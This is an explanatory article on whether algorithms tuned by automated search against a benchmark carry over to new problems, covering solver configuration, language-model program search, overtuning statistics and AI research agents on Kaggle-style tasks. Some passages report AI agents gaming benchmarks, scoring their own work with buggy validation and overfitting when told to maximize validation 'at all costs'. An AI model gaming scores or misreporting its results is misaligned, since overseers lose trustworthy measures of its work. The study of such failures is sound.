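# Do algorithms found by automated search against one benchmark work elsewhere?

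## What it means to search for an algorithm against a benchmark

Automated algorithm search uses a computer to find or improve an algorithm by trial and error. The computer proposes candidates, runs each one on a fixed set of test problems, and keeps those with the best scores. The test problems and the scoring rule make up a benchmark. Engineers have tuned the settings of solvers this way for about two decades. Since about 2023, language models have extended the method to an algorithm's code. AI agents now use it in machine-learning research, including to find attacks on AI systems and defenses against those attacks.

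The measured gains can be very large. *A Survey of Methods for Automated Algorithm Configuration* (Schede, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) cites a case in which better settings cut the average running time of SPEAR, a solver for logic problems, from 787.1 seconds to 1.5 seconds on software-verification problems. Someone with other problems to solve will want to know how much of that gain to expect.

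Whether an algorithm found this way works on other problems depends partly on whether "other problems" means a fresh batch of the same kind or a different task on a different machine. Results can also vary when only the search system changes. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) took programs that four search systems had evolved on the public tests of programming-contest problems and scored them again on the private tests. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 despite having improved on the public tests.

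### The loop and its three forms

People ran the loop by hand before they automated it. *ParamILS* (Hutter, Hoos and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual manual routine: start from some settings, change one value, keep the change if performance improves, and stop when no single change helps. Their program, also called ParamILS, automates this routine and adds random jumps so that the search can move on from settings that no single change improves. It stores the best candidate found so far, which they call the incumbent.

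The loop hardly changes when the candidates are programs. In *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) wrote a deliberately minimal version. It shows a language model the best program so far, asks for a new one, scores it, and replaces the old program if the new one does better. They compared this loop with repeatedly asking GPT-3.5 for new programs without feeding back any scores. The loop did better on average, even when the model on its own had ten times as many queries. The scores therefore account for much of the loop's success, so the choice of problems used to score the candidates (the tuning problems) matters.

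**Algorithm configuration** searches over the settings of an existing algorithm. Glucose, a solver that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, has 41 parameters. Version 10 of CPLEX, a commercial optimization solver, has about 80. Running every candidate on every tuning problem would waste most of the computing time, so the standard tools run weak candidates on fewer problems. The tool irace does this through races, as *A Framework for Generating Informative Benchmark Instances* (2022) describes. It generates random settings, runs them all on a few problems, uses a statistical test to drop the worst, and continues with the rest on further problems until only a few good ones remain. Later races start from new settings near the survivors. SMAC fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick promising settings. As Lindauer, Eggensperger and colleagues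 (2021) explain in *SMAC3*, it gives weak candidates only a few runs and collects results on many problems before a new candidate can replace the current best.

**Program search** searches over the code of the algorithm itself, today usually with a language model proposing the changes. Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, treat FunSearch as the founding system. It found new heuristics (quick rules that give good but not guaranteed solutions) for packing items into bins. The system in *Evolution of Heuristics* (2024) evolves a plain-language description of each idea along with the code, and needs only a few thousand requests to the language model. AlphaEvolve, Google's 2025 system, uses a fast model to propose many changes and a stronger one for the changes that matter most. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, and only correct programs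 with top scores go back into the pool, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). AlphaEvolve produced a scheduling rule that Google runs on its own computing clusters.

The tuning sets in this work can be very small. Zhang and colleagues used 20 bin-packing problems of 250 items each, five of 5,000 items each, and 64 route-planning problems of 100 cities each. For some goals, the small size hardly matters. FunSearch also built a record-size set of points for the cap set problem, a mathematical puzzle. Those points are themselves the answer, so the result doesn't have to work on other problems.

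Configuration and program search overlap. *irace-evo* (Chacón Sartori, 2025) extends irace to change settings and code together. Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model label every code edit in 121 program-search runs, and the most common kind was a change to numerical settings. This suggests that a good deal of program search is configuration done with more compute.

**AI agents that run research** search the widest space of candidates. An agent here is a language model that can edit files, launch experiments and read the results. Its candidate might be a whole training procedure, and it can run experiments of its own choosing between official scorings. Pelleriti and colleagues point to existing benchmarks for such agents, covering machine-learning competitions, long algorithm-engineering projects and frontier research. The scoring method stays fixed, as in the narrower searches, but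 the agent's freedom also gives it more ways to game the benchmark by raising its score without solving the task.

### The setup in symbols

One description fits all of these searches. Let $D$ be a probability distribution over problems: it fixes which problems turn up and how often. Let $s(a,x)$ be the score of algorithm $a$ on problem $x$, with higher scores better. The true average score of an algorithm is

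$$S(a) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,s(a,x)\,].$$

Nobody can compute this, because in practice nobody knows $D$. The search works with $n$ tuning problems $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and the average over those:

$$\hat S_n(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(a,x_i).$$

An ideal search returns the candidate in the set $A$ with the highest tuning average, $\hat a = \arg\max_{a \in A} \hat S_n(a)$. The user cares about $S(\hat a)$. Schede and colleagues define the problem the same way, but minimize a cost instead of maximizing a score.

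For an algorithm that someone picked in advance, $\hat S_n(a)$ is a fair estimate of $S(a)$ if the tuning problems are a random sample from $D$. For the winner of a search it is too optimistic. Hutter and colleagues give the reason: the same problems serve both to choose the winner and to grade it. Averaging over the luck of which tuning problems came up, and holding the set of candidates fixed,

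$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat S_n(\hat a)\big] \;\ge\; \max_{a \in A} S(a) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[S(\hat a)\big].$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the best of several noisy scores is, on average, at least as high as the score of any one candidate fixed beforehand. The gap may be negligible or large. In the worst cases the search overtunes, ending with a candidate that is truly worse than one it had chosen earlier. An unbiased measurement needs held-out problems, which the search never uses. The example on *The irace Package*, IRIDIA's web page for the tool, has 200 random route-planning problems for tuning and another 200 for testing.

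The setup descends from John Rice's 1976 algorithm selection problem, which is to choose among several algorithms for a given problem. In the modern statement on COSEAL's *Algorithm Selection* page, the task is to find a mapping $\sigma$ from problems to algorithms that maximizes the expected performance of $\sigma(x)$ on $x$, for $x$ drawn from $D$. A benchmark search usually returns one algorithm for every problem, which is a mapping that ignores its input. In Rice's version, a score always belongs to an algorithm and a problem together, so "the best algorithm" is defined only once $D$ is specified.

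### Four steps away from the tuning problems

An algorithm shows transfer when it keeps its advantage over an existing method on problems that differ from the tuning problems in some stated respect. Four such differences, roughly in order of increasing distance, are:

1. **Fresh problems from the same distribution.** IRIDIA's second set of 200 route-planning problems is an example. Only the luck of the draw separates the two sets, so ordinary statistics applies: more tuning problems bring the tuning average closer to the true one.
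2. **A shifted distribution of the same problem.** The task is still bin packing, say, but the item sizes now follow a different pattern. The name for this is distribution shift.
3. **Larger size or scale.** A search tunes a route-planning rule on 100 cities and the user has 10,000, or it tunes a training method on a small neural network and a company wants it for a large one. People often plan for this step from the outset, because scoring thousands of candidates at full size costs too much.
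4. **A new task, model or machine.** Someone runs code tuned for speed on one chip on another chip, or aims an attack developed against one language model at a different one.

The ordering is only a rule of thumb. An algorithm may cope with problems ten times larger but fail after a mild change in the inputs. The first two steps also overlap in practice. *Automated Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2022) gives a formal definition in which the training problems come from a distribution that only approximates the one the algorithm will meet in use. A test on held-out problems from the same source as the training problems cannot reveal the difference between the two distributions.

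Schede and colleagues note that when engineers tune the settings of a machine learning method (its hyperparameters), a whole dataset counts as a single problem. A search against one dataset therefore has $n = 1$, even if the dataset holds many thousands of examples. Its result can support a claim about new examples from that dataset but is weak evidence about other datasets.

### Retained gain

A convenient summary of transfer is the retained gain: the gain over a baseline on new problems, divided by the gain over the same baseline on the tuning problems. The baseline $b$ is the existing method against which the gain is measured. In the notation above,

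$$R = \frac{S_{\text{new}}(\hat a) - S_{\text{new}}(b)}{\hat S_n(\hat a) - \hat S_n(b)}.$$

Suppose a search finds a new bin-packing rule, and the measure is the percentage of bins used beyond the minimum, so that lower is better and the gain is the reduction. With invented numbers:

| Problems | Baseline | New rule | Gain | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning problems | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2.0 points | |
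| Fresh, same distribution | 4.1% | 2.6% | 1.5 points | 75% |
| Shifted distribution | 3.0% | 3.3% | −0.3 points | −15% |

The baseline has to run on the new problems too. Here the old rule finds the shifted problems easier than the original ones, so comparing the new rule's 3.3% on the shifted problems with the old rule's 4.0% on the originals would wrongly suggest that the new rule is still better.

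The ratio is misleading when the tuning gain is tiny. If the tuning gain is 0.1 points and each average varies by about that much by chance, noise alone can make the retained gain zero or 200%.

The retained gain also depends heavily on the measure, especially for running times. Tuning cut SPEAR's running time from 787.1 seconds to 1.5. If the old settings needed 100 seconds on new problems and the new settings needed 1, the retained gain would be 13% in seconds saved, 19% as a speedup factor (about 525 on the original problems and 100 on the new ones), and 74% on a logarithmic scale, which treats each tenfold speedup as an equal step. All three figures describe the same runs, so a retained gain means little unless the gains on the original and new problems use the same measure and the author names it.

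A weak baseline is harder to spot because it inflates both gains in the ratio. Suppose the new rule wastes 2% of bins on the tuning problems and 3% on new ones. Against a poor baseline that wastes 10% on both, it retains 7 points of an 8-point gain, or 88%. Against a good baseline that wastes 2.5% on both, it gains half a point on the tuning problems and loses half a point on the new ones, so the retained gain is −100%. Zhang and colleagues complained in 2024 that studies of program search mostly compared their results with random search or with simple rules such as putting each item in the first bin with room for it. Hutter and colleagues raise the related worry that one algorithm may beat another only because its developers spent longer tuning it. Their own CPLEX results are more persuasive because the baseline was the vendor's default settings, which had taken a great deal of work to develop.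 The new settings still ran more than ten times faster on average on some sets of previously unseen problems.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

People often cite the mathematical result in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) as proof that gains of this kind cannot carry over, but whether it applies depends on its exact conditions.

Let $X$ be a finite set of possible solutions and $Y$ a finite set of cost values. A problem is a function $f: X \to Y$ that assigns a cost to every solution, so there are $|Y|^{|X|}$ possible problems. An algorithm chooses which solution to try next on the basis of the solutions and costs it has already seen, and it never tries the same one twice. Write $d_m^y$ for the sequence of costs it has seen after $m$ tries. The theorem is that for any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$,

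$$\sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2),$$

where the sum runs over all possible problems. Any measure of performance that depends only on the costs seen therefore has the same average for every algorithm, if every problem counts equally.

For example, if there are four possible solutions and each scores 0 or 1, there are 16 possible problems. Whichever solution an algorithm tries first, that solution scores 0 on 8 of the problems and 1 on the other 8. Whichever it tries second, each group of 8 splits into 4 and 4. Across the 16 problems, the scores seen so far carry no information about the remaining ones, so the algorithm can't use them to choose a better next try.

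Some specialization is unavoidable, because an algorithm that beats random search on one set of problems must do worse than random search, on average, over all the rest. Wolpert and Macready therefore warn readers to be "very wary" of generalizing from results on a few sample problems.

The average over all possible problems is a strange one, though, because almost all of those problems assign values to solutions without any pattern. Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, for a smaller set of equally likely problems, all algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling the values of any problem in the set among the solutions gives a problem that is also in the set. Suppose there are four solutions, each with the value 0 or 1. The four problems in which exactly one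 solution has the value 1 form such a set, and every algorithm needs 2.5 tries on average to find that solution. But by Igel and Toussaint's formula, only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets of problems with four such solutions are closed under permutation, and the share shrinks extremely fast as the number of solutions grows.

Problems that people want solved tend to fail the condition because similar solutions have similar scores. Swapping two neighboring stops on a long delivery route, for example, usually changes its length only a little. Igel and Toussaint show that any limit of this kind, such as a cap on how sharply the score can change between neighboring solutions, is enough to break closure under permutation.

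Wolpert and Macready had already granted that real problems have structure, but they reply that structure helps only if someone knows it and builds it into the algorithm. They express performance as an inner product between a vector for the algorithm and a vector for the distribution of problems, so an algorithm does well to the extent that the two vectors align. Searching against a benchmark can improve that alignment from a sample of problems, without anyone having to write down the structure. The theorem guarantees that the improvement is offset by worse performance on other problems. It doesn't determine whether those are patternless problems that nobody will ever meet or practical ones, such as next year's delivery routes.

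The theorem also covers fewer cases than is often assumed. Wolpert and Macready count only the distinct solutions an algorithm tries, not its running time. They also exclude branch and bound, which CPLEX uses to rule out whole groups of solutions by examining partial ones. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to the speedups for SPEAR and CPLEX.

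## Fresh problems of the same kind: how much of a tuned gain is luck

If part of a gain disappears on new problems from the same source, that part was luck, because the winning algorithm happened to suit the particular problems it was tuned on.

### How selection inflates the winner's score

Suppose a search scores 1,000 equally good candidates on 30 problems. Each candidate's score varies from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 5 points, so its average over 30 problems has a standard deviation of $5/\sqrt{30} \approx 0.91$ points. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore looks about 3 points better than it is, and this gain disappears on fresh problems. With 3,000 tuning problems instead of 30, the illusory gain is about 0.3 points.

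For $K$ candidates with a per-problem standard deviation of $\sigma$, the expected inflation is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{n}}.$$

The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. With 30 problems, going from 1,000 candidates to a million raises it from 3.0 points to 4.4, while using a quarter as many problems doubles it.

In a real search the candidates do differ in quality, and then some of the gain is genuine. If their true scores also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation $\tau$, the expected retained gain of the winner, measured against the average candidate, is

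$$R = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}.$$

For 1,000 candidates and 30 problems with $\sigma = 5$, this gives:

| True spread among candidates ($\tau$) | Winner's apparent gain | Winner's true gain | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3.0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 point | 4.4 | 2.4 | 55% |
| 5 points | 16.5 | 15.9 | 97% |

So the same 30 problems can be enough for one search and far too few for another. Much of the disagreement in the evidence below comes from differences in how much the candidates truly varied relative to the noise in their scores.

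These figures assume that each candidate's luck is independent of the others'. Candidates from one search usually share most of their code or settings, so the same problems tend to be hard for all of them. An easy batch of problems then raises all their scores together, so only the luck specific to each candidate affects which one wins. If the scores of any two candidates have a correlation of 0.9, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-0.9} \approx 0.32$, which reduces it from 3 points to 0.9. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, cite a 2019 result of this kind by Horia Mania and colleagues, who argued that machine learning models submitted to a benchmark often make very similar predictions, and proved tighter limits on overfitting for models that agree more.

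### How many tuning problems are enough

The calculation above gives an average. A developer may want a guarantee instead: with high probability, no candidate's tuning score is far from its true score. Let scores lie between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that one candidate's average over $n$ problems misses its true average by more than $\varepsilon$ to $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With $K$ candidates, the chance that at least one of them misses by that much is at most $K$ times as large. Requiring this to be no more than $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

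$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 1,000 candidates, a 5% chance of failure and a margin of 0.05, the numerator is $\ln 40{,}000 \approx 10.6$ and the denominator is 0.005, so about 2,100 problems are enough. A million candidates would need about 3,500. Halving the margin to 0.025 quadruples the requirement for 1,000 candidates, to about 8,500. With only 30 problems, the margin for 1,000 candidates is 0.42, which is too wide to be useful on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound has to hold for the noisiest possible scores, so the actual errors are often far smaller.

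It also needs a list of candidates fixed in advance, which a search that learns from its scores doesn't have. $K$ must then count every candidate the search could have reached, including those it would have tried if the scores had been different. For programs of 500 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, $K$ is so large that the same margin would require more than a million tuning problems. The bin-packing searches described earlier used 20 or five.

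One remedy is to give the search less feedback. Bertran and colleagues consider an AI agent that is told only whether each submission beat the best so far. With at most 50 submissions, only about 14 million feedback histories can end in a seventh improvement, and each history leads to one model. With 5,000 validation examples (the examples that guide the search), their guaranteed margin is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh.

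Counting fails altogether for a setting that can take any value on a continuous scale. Gupta and Roughgarden (2015), in *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection*, replace the count with the pseudo-dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of algorithms is. Take a set of problems and fix a threshold score for each. If, for every possible pattern of beating and missing those thresholds, some algorithm in the family produces exactly that pattern, the family can fit anything on those problems. The pseudo-dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set for which this is possible. If scores run from 0 to $H$, then

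$$n \;\ge\; c\left(\frac{H}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\left(d + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

problems are enough, where $c$ is a constant. A finite set of $K$ algorithms has a pseudo-dimension of at most $\log_2 K$.

Their main examples are greedy heuristics, which build a solution by repeatedly taking the item that ranks highest. In the knapsack problem, the aim is to fill a bag of limited size with as much value as possible. One family of rules ranks items by $v/s^{\rho}$, where $v$ is an item's value, $s$ its size and $\rho$ the setting to tune. For example, an item of value 10 and size 4 ranks above one of value 6 and size 2 when $\rho = 0$, but below it when $\rho = 1$. They swap order at $\rho \approx 0.74$. Any two items swap order at most once as $\rho$ increases, so on $m$ problems with $k$ items each, the swap points divide the scale of $\rho$ into at most $(mk)^2 + 1$ intervals. All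 values of $\rho$ within an interval give the same solutions. To fit every pattern on $m$ problems, the family would need $2^m$ different behaviors, which soon exceeds the number of intervals as $m$ grows. With 100 items per problem the pseudo-dimension can't exceed 22, and with 1,000 items it can't exceed 29.

More flexible families of algorithms need more data. Gupta and Roughgarden also analyze a family of sorting algorithms with many adjustable parts, and their bound on its pseudo-dimension grows faster than the length of the lists. *How much data is sufficient to learn high-performing algorithms?* (2019), by Maria-Florina Balcan, Carl Kingsford and others, extends the interval argument to any algorithm whose performance, as a function of its settings, breaks into pieces with a simple form. Its guarantees cover clustering, integer programming and some algorithms from computational biology,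 and in the worst case they are within logarithmic factors of the best possible. Balcan's survey *Data-driven Algorithm Design* (2020) warns that a family can be so complex that its members can memorize solutions to the tuning problems. Unrestricted code is such a family, since a program can contain a lookup table.

All these results assume that the tuning problems are drawn independently from the same distribution as the later ones. In Gupta and Roughgarden's motivating example, the US Federal Communications Commission used a greedy heuristic in an auction of broadcast spectrum, and its designers chose the exact rule by trial and error on synthetic problems that they believed to be representative. Because the family of rules is simple, the theory supports choosing one this way if the synthetic problems resembled the auction, but it doesn't show that they did.

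### Overtuning in hyperparameter searches

The best measurements of luck in practice come from tuning machine learning methods. A search fits models to training data, compares them on validation data and leaves a separate test set untouched. In this setting, "fresh problems" are new examples from the same dataset.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, separate two effects that people often run together. Let $\lambda_t^*$ be the setting with the lowest validation error after $t$ trials, and let $\text{val}$ and $\text{test}$ be its validation error and its true error on new data. Then

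$$\text{meta-overfitting}_t = \text{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \text{val}(\lambda_t^*),$$

$$\text{overtuning}_t = \text{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \min_{t' \le t}\,\text{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*).$$

Meta-overfitting is the gap between how good the current choice looks and how good it is. Overtuning is the amount by which the current choice is worse than an earlier choice in the same search. Relative overtuning divides that loss by the largest true improvement over the starting setting that any of the choices achieved:

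$$\text{relative overtuning}_t = \frac{\text{overtuning}_t}{\text{test}(\lambda_1^*) - \min_{t' \le t}\,\text{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*)}.$$

Here is an invented search that changed its choice twice:

| Choice | Validation error | Test error | Meta-overfitting | Overtuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting setting | 20.0% | 20.5% | 0.5 points | 0 |
| Second choice | 18.0% | 19.0% | 1.0 points | 0 |
| Final choice | 17.0% | 19.6% | 2.6 points | 0.6 points |

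The second choice looks better than it is, but picking it was still right. The final choice is a mistake that loses 0.6 points of a possible 1.5-point improvement, a relative overtuning of 0.4. A value of 1 means that the search lost all the improvement it had found, and above 1 the user would have done better to keep the starting setting. The retained gain, a separate measure, is 30%, because the validation error fell by 3.0 points and the test error by 0.9.

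Schneider and colleagues computed these quantities for seven public collections of tuning runs: FCNet, LCBench, WDTB, TabZilla, TabRepo, PD1 and *reshuffling*. The collections cover many datasets and learning algorithms, from linear models to neural networks. All the runs in this part of the study tried settings at random or from a fixed grid. About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning. In about 70%, relative overtuning was below 0.1, so the search lost less than a tenth of its best gain. About 10% had values above 1, which means they ended with a worse setting than the one they started from.

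These percentages leave out about 38.5% of the runs. When tuning barely helps, calculating relative overtuning means dividing by a number close to zero, so the study excluded every run whose best true improvement was below 0.001 (on measures such as accuracy, which run from 0 to 1). The exclusion makes sense for measuring how much of a gain is lost, but those runs also matter to someone deciding whether to tune at all. Only about 43% of all runs found a gain above that threshold and kept at least nine-tenths of it.

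Overtuning also varied widely between collections. FCNet had almost none, but in TabRepo and the *reshuffling* collection, more than half the runs overtuned and more than 15% ended worse than they began.

To find out why, Schneider and colleagues analyzed 14,400 runs from the *reshuffling* collection, each of which tried 500 random settings on one of ten classification tasks. Thomas Nagler and colleagues had built the collection so that every combination of learning algorithm, performance measure, dataset size and validation scheme occurred equally often. The odds of overtuning were about half as large with 5,000 examples as with 500. Among the validation schemes, overtuning was most likely with a single split, which uses one fifth of the data as the validation set. Five-fold cross-validation divides the data into five parts and validates on each in turn. Repeating this five times with different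 divisions cut the odds by almost 40% compared with the single split, and when overtuning still occurred, the losses were smaller.

Among the performance measures, overtuning was most frequent with ROC AUC, which scores how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. The odds were about twice those for accuracy. When overtuning occurred, however, it was most severe with accuracy and least severe with log loss, which scores the probabilities a model assigns and not just its final answers. This makes sense, because accuracy ignores how close each decision was, which would help to distinguish two similar models.

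Overtuning was more common with flexible learning methods than with simple ones. The odds were about five times as high for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, as for Elastic Net, a simple linear method. Longer searches overtuned more often, although the effect leveled off. Searches guided by a statistical model overtuned slightly more often than random search, but less severely.

A single split of 500 examples leaves 100 for validation. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, which is larger than most differences between reasonable settings. With 5,000 validation examples, the standard deviation falls to 0.6 points. Setting aside extra data just for the final choice, as a precaution, can hurt when the dataset is small. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 study of 118 datasets in which Julien-Charles Lévesque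 found that an extra selection set made the final models worse, because it left less data for everything else.

### Kaggle competitors and AI agents

People search against benchmarks too, and for years researchers expected heavy reuse of the same test data to spoil the results. Competitions on Kaggle, a machine learning website, provide a check, because entrants adjust their models in response to their scores on a public leaderboard, while the final ranking comes from separate data used only once. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared the two rankings in more than one hundred competitions and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting". *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a history of the site's first 15 years, likewise reports that public and final scores generally move in parallel, with considerable variance in both.

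This result is broadly consistent with the arithmetic, because entrants often submit similar models, which reduces the scope for luck, and the inflation grows only slowly with the number of submissions. The result covers only new examples from each competition's own dataset.

AI agents that enter the same competitions have had more trouble. MLE-bench is a set of Kaggle competitions adapted for AI agents, in which an agent earns a medal if its score would have earned one on the human leaderboard. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, raised the medal rate on an easier subset from 39.6% to 47.7% by improving how agents search. But their agents often submitted the wrong candidate. If they had chosen their final submission by test score instead of validation score, the medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher. This somewhat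 overstates the loss, because choosing by test score also rewards candidates that were lucky on the test set.

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, set out to discover what was going wrong. In the earlier setup, agents wrote their own validation code, made their own data splits and reported their own scores. The new system fixes the split once: 80% of the labeled data for training, 10% to guide the search and 10% for the final choice. A separate program does the scoring, and agents see only the resulting number. The table shows the average percentile that the agents would have reached on the human leaderboards of 30 competitions:

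| Scoring | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents score themselves | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed external scoring | 71.8 | 76.0 |

When the agents used their own scoring, they did not improve over two more days of search. With fixed scoring they kept improving, and the gap to the best possible choice shrank to about 4 percentile points. The final choice was about equally good whether it was based on the data that had guided the search or on data the search had not used. If the agents had been overfitting the search data, the unused data should have led to clearly better choices. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that earlier reports of overfitting mostly reflected noise in the evaluation, such as lucky splits and bugs that produced perfect scores. They add that true overfitting may still appear as agents get more compute.

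A lucky split misleads someone who relies on the score as much as memorized data does, but it is fixed by consistent measurement, whereas memorization is fixed by more data. Another team's measurements were also noisy. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026), scores on local validation data predicted test performance with only 72.2% accuracy.

The agents that Bertran and colleagues studied did much better. These agents, based on Claude Opus, worked on eight machine learning tasks, with validation sets of at least 5,000 examples that they could query but not read. Validation and held-out scores tracked each other closely on all eight tasks. On the five classification tasks, in the runs with one-bit feedback, the two scores differed by 0.0 to 1.9 percentage points.

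Bertran's group also tested one explanation for this, that successful strategies consist of a few standard choices. If so, a short description should be enough to rebuild a strategy, and a short description can hold little information about the quirks of one validation set. They gave fresh agents a summary of at most 32 tokens and no access to the validation data. The new agents came within 5% of the original performance, or beat it, at 38 of 41 points in the searches. The researchers then gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximize validation performance "at all costs". At 38 of 102 points, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. Rebuilding from short summaries failed at all 38 and at only 6 of the other 64, so it could serve as a test for overfitting when no held-out data is available.

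Agents overfit without such prompting when they have very little data to score against. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a study of benchmarks for agents that operate computers, a coding agent searched for a way to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on only 32 of them. Using data from six models, each candidate method was fitted to five and scored by its error on the sixth, in rotation, and the agent could revise the method after seeing the error. Over 34 candidates, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 points to 4.00, so the retained gain is about −4%. One held-out model is too few for an exact figure, but almost none of the apparent improvement can have been real. Just 34 candidates were enough to overfit because the agent had only six data points and could design each new candidate to reduce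 the remaining errors.

### Solver settings: large gains within a family

In the tuning of solvers, the candidates often differ enormously, and luck matters less. The largest test with held-out problems is a pair of competitions from 2013 and 2014, which Hutter, Lindauer and colleagues (2015) describe in *The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge (CSSC)*. The entrants were solvers for logical formulas, the same kind of program as SPEAR and Glucose. The organizers tuned each solver separately for each family of problems, with two days of computing on four or five processor cores per tuning method. They chose the settings that did best on the tuning problems and ran only those on at least 250 held-out problems from the same family, with a limit of five minutes per problem. Some results from 2014 show the range:

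| Solver | Problem family | Held-out problems | Unsolved with default settings | Unsolved after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbSAT | 5sat500 (random formulas) | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| Clasp | N-Rooks (chessboard puzzles) | 351 | 81 | 0 |
| Clasp | Graph isomorphism | 351 | 43 | 9 |
| Lingeling | Circuit Fuzz (circuits) | 302 | 30 | 18 |
| Lingeling | IBM hardware verification | 302 | 69 | 69 |
| Clasp | LABS (binary sequences) | 351 | 87 | 93 |

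On 250 problems not used in the search, ProbSAT went from solving none in five minutes to solving all of them in under two seconds on average. Luck can't plausibly explain a gain that large. Lingeling didn't improve on the IBM problems because its developer had used similar problems to choose the default settings, so the baseline was already tuned to them.

In the competition, tuning Clasp on LABS didn't help even on the tuning problems, where the number unsolved rose from 86 to 87. This can happen because a search compares candidates on only some of the problems at first. To investigate, Hutter and colleagues ran a much larger search, with 32 runs of ten days each. The number of unsolved tuning problems fell from 86 to 83, but the number of unsolved held-out problems rose from 87 to 88, so the gain on the tuning problems was luck.

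They also drew 100 settings for Clasp at random and scored them on both the tuning and the held-out problems. About 20 of the 100 beat the default on N-Rooks, but none did on LABS. Across all 100 settings, the rankings on the two sets of problems agreed almost perfectly for both families, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. Among the best 20, the correlation was still 0.98 for N-Rooks but dropped to 0.49 for LABS. The overall correlation can be high simply because terrible settings do badly on both sets. Most of the work in a search is telling good candidates apart, and the tuning problems were a poor guide to that on LABS.

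The organizers did not require these gains to carry over to other families. They attribute the large improvements partly to the fact that developers choose default settings to work reasonably well everywhere, while tuning exploits the peculiarities of one family. There is no reason to expect the tuned settings to work on families without those peculiarities. Tuning to a family also often changed which solver was best. Clasp won the 2014 track that included N-Rooks and LABS, but with default settings it would have come fifth of six.

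*Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter, 2017) describes seven pitfalls in such experiments. Four concern faulty measurement: trusting the solver's answers, failing to stop runs that exceed their time limit, overloading a shared file system, and running the solver differently for different tuning methods. In one case, changing only the form of a file path altered running times by up to 20%.

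Trusting the solver's answers without checking them can be the most damaging mistake, because held-out problems don't expose the error. In 2012 the researchers tuned the solver Glucose and found settings that seemed to set a new record, but the settings triggered a bug. Glucose reported some solvable formulas as unsolvable, which was faster than solving them. When the researchers later reconstructed the case, the faulty settings looked just as good on held-out problems until someone checked the answers.

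The other three pitfalls are forms of overtuning. Many solvers make random choices, determined by a number called the seed. Eggensperger and colleagues tuned a solver called Saps on a single problem, so that only the seed could differ between tuning and testing. Tuning with one seed gave the best results on that seed but poor results on 1,000 others. Tuning with 10 or 100 seeds was slower, but the results carried over better to new seeds. Testing on new seeds is an easy first check, because settings that fail on them will probably fail on new problems as well.

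To avoid overtuning to the problems themselves, they suggest that 50 tuning problems might be enough if the same settings tend to suit all of them. For a varied collection, they recommend at least 300 and preferably more than 1,000. These are rules of thumb, but they agree with the earlier arithmetic. The effect of luck shrinks with the square root of the number of problems, so 20 times as many problems make up for a spread about 4.5 times as wide. They also warn that someone who runs a search ten times must use the tuning problems to pick the best result, because using the held-out problems would turn those into tuning problems too.

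Finally, a search can overtune settings to the machine it runs on. The researchers tuned three solvers on Circuit Fuzz problems, once on Amazon's cloud and once on a university cluster. Minisat-HACK-999ED ranked first on the cloud, and Clasp ranked first on the cluster. When they moved the cloud-tuned settings to the cluster, Minisat-HACK-999ED dropped to last. The performance of this type of solver depends heavily on how a processor stores recently used data, so the search had partly fitted the settings to the hardware.

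Eggensperger and colleagues' clearest example of a gain that failed to carry over to harder problems comes from their reconstruction of another team's experiment, which tuned Lingeling on a mixed set of industrial problems. That team had tuned only on the problems that standard solvers could finish in time and kept the rest for testing. Tuning made Lingeling faster on the easier problems but not on the hard ones, and the correlation between the tuned settings' scores on the two groups was only 0.15. Adding more easy problems would not have fixed this, because the tuning sample came from the wrong distribution. Eggensperger and colleagues recommend tuning on problems with a range of difficulty. For cases where hard problems take too long to use throughout, they mention a compromise by James Styles and Holger Hoos, which is to search on easy problems and then use harder ones to choose among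 the results.

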